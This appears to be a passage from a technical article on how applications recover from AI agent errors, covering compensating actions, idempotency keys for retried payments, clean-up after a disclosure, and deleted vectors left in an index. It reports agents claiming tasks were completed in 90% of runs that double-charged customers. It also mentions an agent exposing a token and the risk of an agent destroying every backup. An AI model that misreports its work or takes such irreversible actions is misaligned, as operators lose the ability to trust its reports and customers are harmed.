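Database designers have long used sagas for lengthy tasks with several steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga pairs each step with an operation that reverses its effects. Suppose an agent creates a renewal order for Harlow Freight, charges the customer and then fails to reserve the vehicles. The application can work backwards, refunding the charge and then cancelling the order.

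A refund does not erase the charge, which may already have pushed Harlow's account into overdraft. An email cannot be unsent, so the agent should send the confirmation only after every other step has succeeded.

SagaLLM, an earlier system for agents, uses a language model to choose the compensating operation and its inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises this because the model may get either wrong, especially when the context is long and complicated and includes several retries. For a payment, a developer can avoid the problem by pairing the "charge" and "refund" tools in code and storing the charge number as soon as the payment service returns it.

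### Retrying a timed-out payment safely

Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge Harlow $2,000 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the service may have made the charge but its reply may have been lost, or the request may still be in progress. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that even an explicit error message does not prove that nothing happened.

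The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The service carries out each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. A safe retry works like this:

1. The application creates the key "Harlow-invoice-881" and stores it with the amount, outside the model's context.
2. At 10:00:00 it sends the charge with the key. At 10:00:30 the request times out.
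3. The agent looks up Harlow's charges and finds none, but the request may still be in progress.
4. The application sends the same charge again with the same key.
5. The service makes the charge for whichever request it processes first, and returns that result for the other.
6. The application records the charge number and marks the invoice as paid.

With no key, the retry in step 4 could charge Harlow twice, even though the agent checked first. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot solve this in general. Let T be the time within which the agent would complete the task if the first request had been lost, λ the delay before a new charge shows up in the list, and δ the time until the first request takes effect. If

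δ > T + λ

then everything the agent sees before retrying is the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that retries in one case will also retry in the other, and the customer pays twice. Waiting before the check works only if the agent knows the longest possible δ, and few services publish it.

Li tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When a reply was lost after the action had finished, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, and the agent received no error message.

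Better models therefore help only with the first kind of failure. Allowing a key on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% with no other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, which is a good reason for the application to manage keys itself. When delays were long and unpredictable, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs, while keys attached by code gave it in 94% and took a minute and a half on average.

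Where a service accepts no key, the agent may have to ask a person whether to retry. The strongest models usually asked when they had no way to check the outcome, and they caused duplicates in 13% of those runs. The rate was higher, at 28 to 31%, when they could look the action up, because they repeated actions that the search did not yet show. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a company has to look for double charges in the payment service's records.

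Idempotency keys prevent repeated actions, but an application that has crashed cannot use them to determine whether the action took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at chosen points in tests with a simulated service. Simple versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, and the full version never did. A version that used keys but did not check with the service after a restart also never repeated the action, but in all 100 relevant trials it could not establish whether the action had happened.

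The full version completed about a seventh as much work per second as the simplest one. It did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, so faults in writing the record left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A company would accept the slowdown and unresolved actions more readily for payments than for routine notes on a support ticket.

### When the agent has disclosed something

Restoring a database does not undo a disclosure, because it cannot make someone forget a salary they have read. The company can only stop further copies from spreading, make the exposed information less useful and tell the people affected.

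Passwords and tokens are the easiest case because the company can replace them. PocketOS's agent included the token in its command, so copies probably existed in its context and in the coding tool's history. Finding every copy would be difficult, but revoking the token makes all of them useless. Revoking it will also interrupt any other software that depends on it, which is another reason to give each program its own token.

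For other information, investigators need to search for copies. They can use the audit record to find every run whose context contained the item, then trace it into summaries, long-term memories, cached replies and messages to other agents. The application should stop active runs first, since an agent could otherwise save the item again after the clean-up. The model server's cache needs cleaning too. Shah and Kathrotia report that this can be done without discarding the whole cache, by restoring a copy saved before the unwanted text entered it.

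Cleaning up too early can destroy data the company wants to keep. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark tasks, someone has committed passwords to a code repository, and teammates' unfinished work survives only in old commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords means discarding such commits, so an agent that does this before recovering the work destroys it permanently. In a real incident, investigators should also save a restricted copy of the evidence before anyone starts deleting.

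The people whose data leaked need to know what the recipients saw and when, so they can protect themselves. The operator also needs to ask the recipients to delete their copies, including any that their own assistants have saved. A deletion may require notification too, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, counts both accidental loss and disclosure of personal data as breaches.

### Deleted passages that remain readable

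Removing a document from a search index may leave a readable trace on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB and deleted 500 with its ordinary delete command. Searches no longer returned those passages, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. Databases often leave deleted vectors in place because removing one properly means repairing the links between its neighbours, which is slow.

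Software can turn a vector back into approximate text. One such model, Vec2Text, guesses a passage, compares the guess's vector with the stolen one and corrects the guess. In a test on 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of names and 46.4% of places. On 1,000 synthetic medical records, it recovered half of the patients' surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but no birth dates.

This attack requires access to the raw files, perhaps through a stolen backup or an administrator's account. The method also failed almost completely on real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. Liu and colleagues caution that a low score on such a test may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. In either case, the vectors stay on the disk, and a better attack could read them later.

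Rebuilding the index without the deleted vectors removes them from the current file. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a faster method called epoch key rotation, which encrypts the deleted vectors and then destroys the key. It took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and the attack then recovered nothing. The encrypted vectors stay in the index as noise, and searches returned 90.4% of the results they should have. The company would therefore still need to rebuild the index eventually.

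The paper's comparison is unfair to rebuilding. It lists rebuilding as no better than ordinary deletion because an attacker might have copied the file beforehand, but key rotation has the same weakness, as the researchers acknowledge in their limitations. A company's own backups also contain earlier copies of vectors, which neither method protects.

Delayed deletion and immutable backups help a company recover from an agent's mistake, but they also preserve data it has promised to erase. The company can reduce this conflict by encrypting each customer's data under a separate key before making any backup. Destroying the key then makes every copy unreadable, provided the key can't be recovered. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common database, can leave a deleted key recoverable on disk. The company must also prevent its agents from destroying keys, because an agent could otherwise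 erase the live data and every backup with one command.
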